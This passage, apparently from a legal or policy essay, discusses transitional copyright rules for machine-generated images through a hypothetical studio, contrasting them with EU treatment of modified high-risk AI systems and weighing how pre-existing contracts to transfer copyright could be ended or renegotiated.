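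Under rule 2, the studio can license the landscape until the end of 2070 if it has copyright now. If its software generates a new sky for the picture in 2031, anyone may copy the sky but not the original mountains. In the European Union, by contrast, a high-risk AI system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt, but a significant change to its design brings the whole system under them. That makes sense for safety, because one new component can make an entire machine dangerous. But in copyright, a court can usually separate the old parts of a picture from the new ones.

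Contracts are the hardest part to settle in advance. Suppose the studio agreed in 2025 to supply a publisher with landscapes until 2030 and to transfer the copyright in each. It cannot transfer copyright in a wholly machine-made landscape produced in 2029. Rule 6 protects the studio from a claim for breach, but the publisher would still be paying for an exclusive right it no longer receives. Parliament could let either side end such an agreement, or leave them to renegotiate the price. Renegotiation is probably better, since the publisher may care more about getting the landscapes on time than about owning them.
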